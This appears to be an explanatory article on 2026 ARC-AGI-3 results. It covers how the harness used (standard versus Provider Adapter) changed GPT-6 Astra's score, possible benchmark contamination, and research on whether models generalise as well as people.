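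The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games reflects how the games were chosen. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only those that at least two of them had solved completely. A typical person would probably not solve every game.

The best official scores rose very quickly in 2026.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
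| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Scores did not improve in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores from before and after June are also not strictly comparable. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize changed its instructions that month to invite the model to carry notes forward, and did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. The change might explain some of the rise to 1.5%, but it can't explain the later jump to 30.2%, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), because both scores came under the new instructions.

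### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, has a second score of 99.9% on the same games. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning.

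| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are each harness's best result, reached at different levels of effort. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

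The companies had already argued about this in July, when an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the low score on the missing memory. The Decoder reports that OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures a model together with its technical set-up, while ARC Prize replied that a common set-up makes comparisons fair. A person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human test, but the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

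The gap means that a generalisation score measures the whole agent, including its memory, not just the trained network. ARC Prize now reports both figures.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It can therefore work out the rules of unfamiliar games and act on them efficiently. How it acquired this ability is unknown, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but this doesn't show whether the training included similar games or whether the developers chose environments to improve generality.

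This matters because a company could generate millions of similar games and train on them. ARC-AGI-3 would then be closer to a new Procgen level than to a new kind of task. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt hadn't included it. ARC Prize mentions no such sign in its account of Astra, but that doesn't show what the model trained on.

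Preparing a system for particular games can make its scores a misleading measure of generalisation. With a harness that researchers built after studying three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

### Do models still generalise worse than people?

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models still generalise worse than people. The first ARC-AGI-3 results, four months later, seemed to support this, since people could solve every game and no model reached 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge of a domain in a way that human reasoning does not. ARC Prize also expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the models solved.

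By September that expectation had proved wrong. A model with memory of its own reasoning now learns these games in fewer actions than most people do. Citing ARC-AGI-3 as proof that models can't handle unfamiliar tasks now means relying on outdated results.

The broader claim is harder to settle because the score counts only the actions taken during the test, not the prior knowledge and practice that Chollet's definition of intelligence includes. The human players had no special training, and Astra's preparation is unknown. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model is AGI.

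### What an average reward has achieved

Because Astra's training is secret, the clearest evidence comes from much smaller models. Zeng and colleagues used a reward that didn't depend on the held-out environments, and the models still improved there. Some generalisation therefore doesn't need a reward of its own. The gains were modest and were on problems with checkable answers. When Liu and colleagues used the same kind of reward in a single environment, ability elsewhere declined.

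Silver and colleagues would expect this, since the reward was simple in both cases and the variety differed. But Zeng and colleagues were aiming at generality when they chose that variety, because they designed their environments to teach reasoning skills that would carry over to other problems. They weight the environments equally, so the mix of training problems depends on which environments they include. If they added 50 coding environments to the 400, the new ones would supply 11% of the training problems without any change to the reward.
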